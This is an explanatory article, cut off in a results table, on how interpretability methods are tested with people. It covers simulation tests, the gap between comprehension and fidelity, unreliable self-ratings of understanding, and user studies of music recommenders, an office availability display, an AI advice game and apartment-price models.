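# Testing interpretability on people: simulation tests and the quality of users' mental models

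## What a simulation test measures and what a rating measures

A simulation test is a common way to check whether an interpretability method makes an AI model's behaviour understandable to people. A person studies an explanation of the model and then predicts its output, and the researcher counts the correct predictions. In the user study of *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants saw explanations of decisions made by a program that classifies photographs of birds, and they selected a class for each one. An answer counted as a success when it matched the classifier's choice, even if the classifier had misidentified the bird. If the classifier labelled a house sparrow "song sparrow", a participant would have to answer "song sparrow" to pass, and naming the correct species would count as a failure.

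A model here is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of a bird or a loan application into a yes or a no. Most current models learn to do this from examples, and their calculations usually involve too many numbers for anyone to follow. An explanation is whatever the researcher gives people to help them understand the model, such as a picture with the important regions highlighted, a set of similar past cases or a short rule. From the explanation and from watching the model work, a person builds a mental model of how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a mental model as a user's understanding of the AI system.

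Simulatability is the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used an earlier, stricter definition that covered only models a person can hold in mind as a whole, working through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. Few models meet this standard, and Lipton pointed out that long rule lists and deep decision trees, which have a reputation for clarity, can also fail it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, require only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term the same way. The looser definition lets researchers test people on large neural networks, but a correct prediction no longer proves that the person followed the calculation.

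### Three levels of evaluation

The framework behind most of these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted other ways to evaluate it by how much human work each one needs.

Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether the explanations improve the diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, and uses it as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last approach most appropriate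 once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, for example that shallow trees are easier to understand.

Simulation tests belong to the human-grounded level. Testing at this level is cheaper, because lay participants cost less than doctors and are easier to find, and it gives the researcher more control. In a hospital, the difficulty of the case, the doctor's experience and the time of day all affect the outcome along with the explanation. In an abstract task, the researcher can fix the difficulty, impose a time limit and vary one feature of the explanation at a time. Ideally, the result then depends only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct.

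The simplified task is a proxy for the work the explanation is meant to support, so using it assumes that it preserves what matters about that work. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed how to design such tasks among the field's open problems. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies, warn that even slight differences between the proxy and the intended application may void the findings. Testing lay participants raises a similar worry, because a student who can predict a diagnostic model's output from an explanation may be reading that explanation quite differently from a radiologist.

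For the human-grounded level Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three kinds of task:

- In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, they get an input, the model's output for it and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

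The forced choice measures which explanation people prefer. Participants don't have to predict anything, so we can't tell from their choices whether either explanation taught them something about the model.

The meaning of counterfactual simulation has since changed. In Hase and Bansal's version, the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the result. If a model has refused a loan application, a participant in the 2017 version must work out what would turn the refusal into an approval. In the newer version, the participant learns that the applicant now earns 5,000 more a year and predicts whether the model still refuses. Hase and Bansal made the switch because their version scales better than asking people for creative answers. It is probably also easier, since the participant judges one given change instead of searching through all possible changes, and with two possible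 outputs a guess is right half the time. Below, counterfactual simulation means the newer task, in which a person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version. Usage still varies, and the survey by Rong and colleagues keeps the older definition.

Papers that propose explanation methods often don't test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. That percentage is surely too low for the whole field, because the keyword search missed papers that mention a user study only in the body text. A smaller survey that Suh and colleagues cite, covering 300 papers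 from leading conferences, found user evaluations in one in five. Even by that figure, most methods are published without evidence that anybody understood the explanations.

Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and in many the evaluation was essentially a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the method was explainable. An earlier literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), similarly found that few studies examined users' mental models directly, and that those that did relied on self-reports or on interviews after the experiment.

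### Comprehension, effectiveness and fidelity

Self-reports and predictions can disagree because a person's mental model can match the explanation without matching the model being explained. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines comprehension as how closely the mental model matches the explanation, and effectiveness as how closely it matches the model being explained. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour. A computer can measure fidelity without participants by running both the explanation and the model on the same inputs and counting how often they agree.

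Schwalbe and Finzel list three more human-grounded measures. Time efficiency is how long a person needs to build a workable mental model, which matters more to someone in an automated car than to a scientist with time to spare. Degree of understanding applies to interactive systems, where the user can ask for more explanation. It measures how much the person has understood so far, and so how much remains to be explained. Information amount is how much a person thinks a single explanation conveys. One could compute a version of it from information theory, but Schwalbe and Finzel note that researchers usually have to ask the person.

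An invented example shows how comprehension, effectiveness and fidelity are related. A bank uses a complicated model to approve or refuse loans, and explains it to staff with the simple rule that it approves applicants whose debts are below a third of their yearly income. The bank has checked the rule against the model on 100 applications, and the two agree on 80, so the rule's fidelity is 80%.

A clerk who learns the rule and applies it without error has full comprehension. The clerk predicts the model's decisions on those 100 applications and gets 80 right, so effectiveness is 80%. Further study of the rule cannot raise it, because the rule itself gives a different answer from the model on the other 20.

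Now suppose the clerk misapplies the rule on 10 applications in 100, at random, so that a mistake is equally likely whether the rule is right or wrong about the model.

| | Rule agrees with the model (80) | Rule disagrees with the model (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk applies the rule correctly (90) | 72 correct predictions | 18 wrong predictions |
| Clerk misapplies the rule (10) | 8 wrong predictions | 2 correct predictions |

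The clerk predicts the model correctly in 74 cases. Two of those are luck: the rule gave the wrong answer, the clerk slipped, and with only two possible answers the slip landed on the right one. Writing c for comprehension and f for fidelity, both as fractions, the general formula for yes/no outputs with independent errors is

effectiveness = cf + (1 − c)(1 − f).

With c = 0.9 and f = 0.8 this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

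How much it helps to understand an explanation better depends on the explanation's fidelity, f. Each extra point of comprehension adds 2f − 1 points of effectiveness, which is 0.6 of a point for this rule. For a rule that agrees with the model only half the time, the gain is zero, and a clerk who understands the rule perfectly still predicts no better than a coin flip. If a rule agrees with the model less than half the time, understanding it better makes the clerk's predictions worse. When the explanation is the model itself, such as a short decision tree that the bank prints in full, fidelity is 100% and effectiveness equals comprehension.

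The formula also shows a trade-off between an explanation's fidelity and how easily people can apply it. Simplifying an explanation usually lowers its fidelity, as Schwalbe and Finzel observe, because it leaves out unusual cases. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a page of conditions that agrees with the model on 95% of applications, but clerks apply the page correctly only 70% of the time. Their effectiveness is 68%. If they had kept the short rule and applied it correctly 95% of the time, it would have been 77%. Schwalbe and Finzel mention fidelity and accessibility, meaning how little effort an explanation demands, as possible proxies for effectiveness. Fidelity alone would be misleading here, because the page has higher fidelity but lower effectiveness, which is what the bank cares about. Accessibility would favour the short rule, which is the better explanation in this example,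 but it would favour that rule just as much if the rule agreed with the model only half the time.

The independence assumption may be wrong, because an experienced clerk may depart from the rule where it looks silly, and the model may depart from it in the same cases. If all 10 slips fell among the 80 agreements, the clerk would predict 70 decisions correctly. If all 10 fell among the 20 disagreements, the score would be 90, which is higher than the rule's own. A participant who beats the fidelity of the explanation is therefore drawing on something else, perhaps knowledge of lending or memory of earlier outputs. The independence calculation also assumes two possible answers, so a slip matches the model's decision whenever the rule is wrong. With hundreds of possible outputs, slips would almost never match, and the clerk's 74% would shrink towards 72%.

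An average fidelity of 80% also doesn't show where the failures lie. The rule might be perfect for salaried applicants and worthless for the self-employed. Schwalbe and Finzel list a separate measure, coverage, for the size of the region in which an explanation holds. Because failures can be concentrated in one group, the choice of test items can decide the result. A simulation test built only from salaried applicants would find no gap between comprehension and effectiveness. Hoffman and colleagues accordingly ask for a clear rationale for the cases included in a prediction task.

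Comprehension of 0.8 with fidelity of 0.9 also produces a score of 74%. Low fidelity calls for a better explanation, while low comprehension calls for clearer wording or more practice. To tell the two problems apart, the researcher can also ask the clerk what answer the rule gives for each application, which tests comprehension through behaviour. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) similarly defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

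### What "could make sense" depends on

Few researchers ask that second question. Schwalbe and Finzel write that researchers mostly measure comprehension by asking participants whether they "could make sense" of what they saw. They add that the answer depends on the participant's background knowledge, biases and cognition, and can reveal vocabulary that doesn't suit the user.

The best argument for asking participants about an explanation concerns its vocabulary. Every explanation is made of units that Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A chunk may be a raw feature, such as one entry on a form, a named concept that covers many features, as "neurological disorder" covers a collection of diseases, or a typical example. What counts as a single chunk depends on the reader. A loan officer knows "debt-to-income ratio" as one familiar idea, while a first-time applicant has to work through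 two amounts and a division. The number of chunks matters too, and so does their arrangement, because a hierarchy can limit how much a person has to process at once. Readers won't understand an explanation that uses chunks they lack, however faithful it is, so it is useful for the researcher to hear from a participant that it made no sense.

When people say they understand something, their answer is harder to interpret. According to Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people commonly judge their own understanding within seconds, from cues such as familiarity and ease of processing. The researchers asked 329 undergraduates to rate how well they understood the workings of 41 devices, such as a stapler, a kite and a car. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it opened up or taken apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average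 rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for the others, and 40 of the 41 devices got higher ratings when shown whole. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, so there is no reason to think that one group knew more about the devices. If the effect carries over to AI, an explanation that shows more of a model's inner workings could get lower ratings than one that shows less, even if people learn the same amount from both.

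Asking people to use their understanding also changes how they rate it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard procedure, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil devised. Participants rate how well they understand 48 items such as zippers and can openers, write step-by-step explanations of four of them, answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account, and then rate themselves again. Ratings are lower after people try to explain than before. The drop is larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and an explanation of an AI model is supposed to convey a mechanism. A researcher who collects ratings before a simulation test should therefore expect higher ratings than one who collects them afterwards.

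This leaves open whether people can sense that an explanation is wrong. A small check of Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire for participants in such studies, gives a first indication. The scale measures how well users feel they understand the system, with statements like "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" and others about sufficient detail, completeness and usefulness. Eight volunteers used it to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that only approached statistical significance with so few people. But the bad explanations were sparse and padded with irrelevant details as well as partly incorrect, so the volunteers may have reacted to the writing and missed the errors.

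Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, removed that ambiguity in a different field. They made two videos about the concept of force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same visuals, the same speaker and similar readability. One taught correct physics, while the other taught the common misconception that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out. Each of 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, watched one of the videos. They then rated their belief that they had received and understood a good explanation, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). The false-video group averaged 1.66 and the correct-video group 1.71, which is no real difference. Their scores on the knowledge test differed much more. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how far people held the misconception, the false-video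 group scored 0.65 and the correct-video group 0.35. On correct physics, they scored 0.50 and 0.63 respectively.

In the terms of the loan example, both groups comprehended their explanation, but only one explanation had high fidelity to the physics, and the ratings did not reflect that difference. This result may not generalize, since it comes from a single topic on which the false account fits everyday experience. People might be more suspicious of a false explanation of an AI model if it clashed with common sense. But explanations of loan decisions tend to sound sensible whether or not they are accurate, so the physics result seems a fair guide to them.

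The rule about debts and income is short, plausible and written in words the clerk already knows. When asked whether it makes sense, the clerk says yes, and would say the same whether the rule agreed with the model on 100% of applications or on 55%. Fidelity is how closely the rule matches the model, and the clerk has seen only the rule, so more honest answers or a finer scale would not help. The clerk could begin to notice a mismatch only by comparing the rule with the model's actual outputs, which is already part of what a simulation test involves.

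Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that satisfying explanations can produce particularly strong illusions of understanding and may leave people with less reason to look deeper. One illusion they list is the recipient's belief that an explanation is correct and complete. Convincing people is also different from teaching them. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility, the likelihood that a user accepts a model as an explanation, from comprehensibility. They collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people and found no general preference for shorter rules, and some preference for longer ones in two of four subject areas. A bank that chose its rule by such judgements might well pick a long rule over a short one, regardless of how well its clerks could use it.

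What a rating measures also depends on its wording. The survey by Rong and colleagues quotes items from different studies such as "I understand this decision algorithm" and "The explanation(s) help me to understand…". A claim to understand the algorithm is about effectiveness, while a claim to understand the explanation is about comprehension. The clerk could truthfully claim to understand the explanation but be wrong about understanding the algorithm. The survey separates subjective understanding, which questionnaires capture, from objective understanding, which requires a task to measure. It recommends collecting both because the two often differ. Hase and Bansal, for instance, did not find that quality ratings predicted how much an explanation helped.

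Simulation tests can mislead too, because people can predict well for bad reasons. If the bank's model approves 74 of every 100 applications, a clerk who always answers "approve" matches the score of 74% without reading the rule. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a subtler case. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer but then gave a verbal reason for it that would have failed on slight variants of the problem. A test that used only the original question would not have revealed the flaw in that reason. Changing the inputs, as counterfactual simulation does, is one way to detect such flaws.

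Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Hoffman and colleagues describe the prediction task as a quick window into a mental model and recommend that each prediction come with a confidence rating and a free answer justifying it, though someone then has to read and code the answers. Researchers can check confidence in particular answers item by item, which they can't do with a general feeling of understanding. In the bird study in *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants who used the paper's own method averaged 2.95 on a four-point confidence scale when they were correct and 2.32 when they were incorrect, so they had at least some sense of when they were wrong.

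## A music recommender: drawing out what users believe about the system

A prediction test shows how well a person's mental model works but reveals little about what the model contains. To learn that, researchers ask people what they believe about a system and compare the answers with how the system operates. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) did this in *Tell Me More?* with AuPair, an internet radio service they had built.

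A listener starts an AuPair station by naming an artist, and the program plays music by similar artists from a library of about 36,000 songs. It calculates similarity from the words people use to describe each artist. Listeners can steer a station by rating songs, saying that a song is too mellow, giving words to prefer or avoid, or excluding, say, everything from the 1980s.

The 62 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. All got a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half, chosen at random, got 15 more minutes on how the recommender works: which properties of a recording the program measures, where its descriptive words come from, and how a standard formula gives distinctive words more weight. Someone who knows about the formula can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies". Kulesza and colleagues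 wanted the short tutorial to produce a functional mental model, which means knowing how to use a system, and the long one to add a structural model, which means knowing how and why it works. Everyone then used AuPair as they liked until the fifth day, having been asked to spend at least two hours on it.

Participants answered the same six multiple-choice questions after the tutorial and again on the fifth day. Each question described a goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to The Beatles, and offered four actions, of which one would work best. This is close to the 2017 version of counterfactual simulation, in which a person works out what change would produce a different output. Participants also reported how many of the four actions they could rule out, which gave a confidence weight from 1 to 4. With correctness counting as +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one,

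score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence),

so scores run from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers at full confidence and two wrong ones at the lowest gets 16 − 2 = 14. With the same answers and the confidence reversed, the score is 4 − 8 = −4. A person who guesses at random and admits it averages −3, while one who guesses with full confidence averages −12.

The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both days, with or without the confidence weights. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two days, so a quarter of an hour of teaching raised scores more than days of use did. The test favoured that group, though, because each question was about one kind of control, and the extra material described how the recommender responds to each control.

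Participants' ratings of their own understanding changed much more than their scores. On the first day, the short-tutorial group averaged 4.5 out of 7 and the long-tutorial group 5.6. By the fifth day, the averages were 5.25 and 5.3. The short-tutorial group had become nearly as confident as the long-tutorial group without a detectable improvement in their test scores. A researcher who collected only ratings on the last day would have concluded that the longer tutorial made no difference.

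Satisfaction with the playlists did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants' final scores for understanding the recommender did not predict it. Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on how much those scores improved. Participants who improved most were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, and they spent less time on it. These relationships are weak. Improvement accounted for 7% of the variation in perceived benefit, and none of the results involving improvement would remain significant after a standard correction for the nine tests in that part of the analysis. The study gives better evidence that the longer tutorial did no harm. The group that received it reported no more mental effort, and 22 of its 30 members ended the study more confident about tackling unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of 32 in the other group.

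### Soundness and completeness

In that study, a human tutor explained the system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues replaced the tutor with printed sheets and varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system. If a bank's model weighs five facts about an applicant, a page that correctly describes how it uses two of them is sound but incomplete.

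Soundness is also stricter than fidelity. A simple rule could agree with a complicated model on nearly every application and still be unsound, because the model reaches its answers differently.

The 2013 recommender had more parts to explain than AuPair. It searched the listening records of about 200,000 users on the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and picked 20 artists those users often played. It then ran 25 popular songs by each artist through 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, in this case about properties of the song such as tempo and loudness. Each tree voted on whether the participant would like the song, and the eight songs with the strongest support became the playlist.

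Seventeen people without a computing background took part, in sessions of less than two hours. Every one of them had a full list of the song properties the program could use. The rest of the material depended on the group:

| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of why the program chose a song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
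| High / high (4 people) | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium (5) | One tree built to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High / low (4) | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high (4) | A one-property rule built to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the program had recommended it. The mental-model score was the number of correct statements the participant made, in these answers and in a final questionnaire, minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

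The group whose sheets were high in both soundness and completeness took three of the four top scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest sheets to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 properties that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't, while the other participants named 4.3 and 6.3. Accurate detail also drew people's attention away from the flow chart. Those given the real trees looked at it only about half as often as those given the one-property rule, and fewer of them understood how the program picked artists.

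The scoring may explain some of the medium group's trouble. The researchers counted it as an error to say that the program followed a single path through a decision tree. But the medium group's sheet showed a single tree, so a participant who accurately repeated it would lose a point. The score therefore measures effectiveness, and an unsound sheet could lower it even for participants who understood the sheet perfectly. Comparing the two groups that saw the real trees is fairer. Of those, the group with the complete sheets scored far higher, though each group had only four people.

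Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, and none of the sheets prevented this. One participant read the list of properties several times and then asked whether the computer took lyrics into account.

Participants also rated the accuracy and completeness of their explanations on 21-point scales. The two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average, and people with accurate but partial sheets gave much the same pattern of answers as people with simplified but broad ones. However, the three lowest combined ratings came from the group with the one-property rule, and one member of that group complained that the explanation kept going back to loudness. The trainee teachers, who watched a plausible but false physics video once, had shown no such suspicion. The listeners were given the same limited reason repeatedly,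 alongside songs they could hear.

However, distrust was not linked to poor understanding. The people with the one-property rule had the second-highest average score, and they were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort.

### Ways of eliciting a mental model

The 2012 multiple-choice score and the 2013 count of spoken statements are both meant to measure a user's mental model, but how talkative the user is can affect only the second. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies that elicited people's mental models, describes the concept as fragmented and the methods as diverse. Hoffman and colleagues compare the main methods, and the following table applies them to AuPair.

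| Method | What a participant would do | What it captures | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talk while adjusting a station | Rich detail about beliefs as they arise | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Retrospection | Describe their reasoning afterwards, perhaps over a video replay | Rich detail, or a quick impression if done by questionnaire | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
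| Card sorting | Group cards such as "tempo", "genre" and "rating" by similarity | Which concepts a person connects | Little about events or processes |
| Choosing the nearest account | Pick the diagram closest to their own view | A quick impression | People overestimate their understanding here too |
| Finding faults | Look for errors in a written account of AuPair | Wrong or oversimplified beliefs | Researchers must plant the errors, and people may explain them away |
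| Drawing a diagram | Sketch how ratings and words lead to songs | A thorough picture that can include causes | Drawing takes time |
| Prediction | Say what AuPair will play after a given change | A quick impression | Reasons need a separate question, and the choice of cases needs a justification |

Researchers can also ask participants to explain in their own words how the system works. They can score these explanations by breaking an expert's account into small claims and counting how many the participant also makes. Hoffman and colleagues break a three-sentence explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete claims, such as that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. The percentage that a participant reproduces suggests how complete their mental model is, but it doesn't reflect false beliefs, which the 2013 music study subtracted from its scores.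 Explaining something also helps people understand it, so this method can improve the mental model it is supposed to measure.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method and, to keep the work manageable, giving the slow ones to a representative sample of 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of those participants' mental models correlates with their task performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

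### Beliefs about an office system over six weeks

Kulesza and colleagues tested people at the start and end of five days. In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues followed eight office workers in a university's human resources department for six weeks and interviewed each five times. Screens outside four managers' offices showed a colour between red and green to indicate whether the manager could be interrupted. A statistical model, trained for three months on the managers' own hourly reports, chose the colour from signs such as keyboard activity and the sound of talking. In one of the two office buildings, the screens also listed up to three signs that had contributed most to the current estimate.

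The workers' beliefs about what the system sensed improved somewhat. They named fewer sensors as the weeks went by but still got about two right. Their reasons for dropping a sensor were not always good. One participant ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", which happened to be correct. Another had a sensible reason for ruling out sound, that the display hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office, but the system did sense sound.

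The workers' beliefs about how the system turned these signs into a colour hardly changed. Two described a short list of yes-or-no rules, and two described a ranking of activities by importance. Three thought that the system compared current activity with the manager's usual level, which came closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. This participant, when asked why the display might be red when the manager was free, suggested that the manager had finished her work but not yet pressed the key. Hoffman and colleagues call this kind of argument a "knowledge shield", which lets a person keep an oversimplified belief despite contrary evidence.

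The listed signs made no measurable difference to any of this. Workers who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the following week's interview, and the worker who believed the display was controlled manually thought the list was the manager's justification for the colour. Tullio and colleagues suggest that the information was too low-level because it named inputs without saying how the system combined them. The workers also had little reason to revise their ideas. People reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of the 43 short surveys completed at the doors. With four people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it agrees with the AuPair result that using a system does not by itself teach people how it works.

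### Right predictions from a wrong account

The worker who believed in manual control might have done quite well on a simulation test. A manager would presumably choose red during a phone call, and the statistical model also tended towards red when it detected talking. Manual control and the model would produce different colours in unusual cases. The system couldn't detect whether anyone was in the office, so it sometimes showed an absent manager as available, which a manager setting the colour by hand would have less reason to do. A few questions about empty offices might therefore expose the worker's mistake, which a test covering only ordinary working hours would miss.

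Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. They also cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns with the opposite mismatch, where people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not predict it any better.

The 2013 recommender shows why being able to describe a system accurately may not help much in predicting what it does. A listener could correctly explain that 100 trees vote on each song and that the songs with the most support win. But to predict whether a particular song will make the playlist, the listener would need to know its tempo, loudness and other measurements, run them through all 100 trees, and compare the result with those of 499 other songs, which few people could do in their heads.

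Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant after reading a description of either what it does or how it works. The assistant occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions that the researchers had prepared. People who had read how it works understood the system better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also judged the assistant more usable, so they may have trusted it too readily.

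### Learning when a system errs

Knowing where a system fails may help users catch its mistakes more than knowing how it works. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied users' mental models of a system's error boundary, the line between inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Workers on a crowdsourcing site played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer and paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had a better than 80% chance of being right.

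The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by noticing where Marvin failed, such as on small circles. On average, their choices got closer to the best possible ones as the rounds went on. One worker first learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those as well. After one more slip on a red circle, she seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant. From about round 45 she made few mistakes, and she never needed a theory of why Marvin had trouble with small circles.

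Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and varied the error boundary. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider. Two equally accurate programs can therefore differ in how useful they are to people, depending on how easy their failures are to describe.

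Workers had the most difficulty when Marvin's errors were irregular. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time when Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group and never outside it, but stayed close to half when it failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that such a boundary is hard to learn. The payoffs probably contributed too. Outside the problem group, accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when the advice is always right. Even a worker who understood the pattern perfectly would therefore earn little more than one who pressed the safe button every time.

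Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in each version from their reported results, to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to find the pattern, so the remaining scores probably overstate how easily people learn one.

Experience with a system's behaviour seems to matter outside this game as well. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that people who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities, although those estimates may also have helped them win. Marvin's users could rely only on experience. A loan officer or a doctor usually has an opinion about the case as well, and can doubt a recommendation that looks wrong even without having seen the system fail on a similar case.

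## Apartment prices: simulating a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also make better use of it. They used apartment prices because anyone who has looked for somewhere to live knows roughly how apartments are laid out and what makes one expensive, and may notice when a model's price is absurd. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and preregistered each one, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

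### One model presented in four ways

In the first experiment, 1,250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. A fifth of the participants worked without a model. The others had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature it uses by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

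The model used either two features, bathrooms and square footage, or all eight. The screen either displayed the model's coefficients or presented it as a black box, showing only which features went in. The researchers randomly assigned people to the four combinations, with about 250 in each group.

All four groups priced the same apartments and, with one exception, got the same prices from the model. A simple model and a complicated one usually give different outputs, so people might follow the simple one less just because it is worse. To rule this out, the researchers gave the eight-feature model the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage as the two-feature model and fitted only the other six to the sales data. They then picked apartments for which the two models' prices matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The unrounded prices differed by up to about $90,000, but participants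 saw only the rounded ones. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants first practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's predicted price, gave their own estimate and then learned the sale price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the sale price themselves. They weren't told the sale prices of these twelve.

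When the output is a price, counting exact matches would treat a near miss like a wild guess, so the researchers measured distances instead. With m for the model's price, u_m for the participant's guess at it, u_a for the participant's own estimate and a for the sale price,

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

prediction error = |a − u_a|.

A low simulation error means the person can predict the model's price, and a low deviation means their own estimate is close to that price.

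### Working out the prices by hand

Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could calculate every price themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues print the formula in the instructions:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,240 square feet, this gives 700,000 + 1,240,000 − 260,000 = $1,680,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.7 million. The apartment had sold for $1.7 million. If someone guessed that the model would predict $1.5 million and, after seeing its prediction, estimated the sale price at $1.6 million, their simulation error would be $200,000, and their deviation and prediction error would each be $100,000.

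The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom in the same space, it gives $816,000. The model therefore adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms, even though they leave less room for everything else. In most apartments extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms, but the formula adds the same amount per bathroom whatever the layout.

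The researchers invented that apartment, so it has no sale price, but a real one shows the same problem. One of the practice apartments had one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet. The model priced it at $840,000 and it sold for $849,000. The eleventh test apartment had the same area and one bedroom but two bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, and it sold for $649,000. (This was the exception to identical prices, because the eight-feature model's price rounded to $1.1 million instead of $1.2 million.)

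Every participant could see the number of bedrooms, even if their model didn't use it. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" problem, after the example of a model that predicts well whether people will go to the cinema each week. Someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person.

### Better simulation, but no better use

The first three rows below give averages for the ten ordinary test apartments, in thousands of dollars.

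| | Visible, 2 features | Black box, 2 features | Visible, 8 features | Black box, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | 132 | 206 | 261 | 239 | – |
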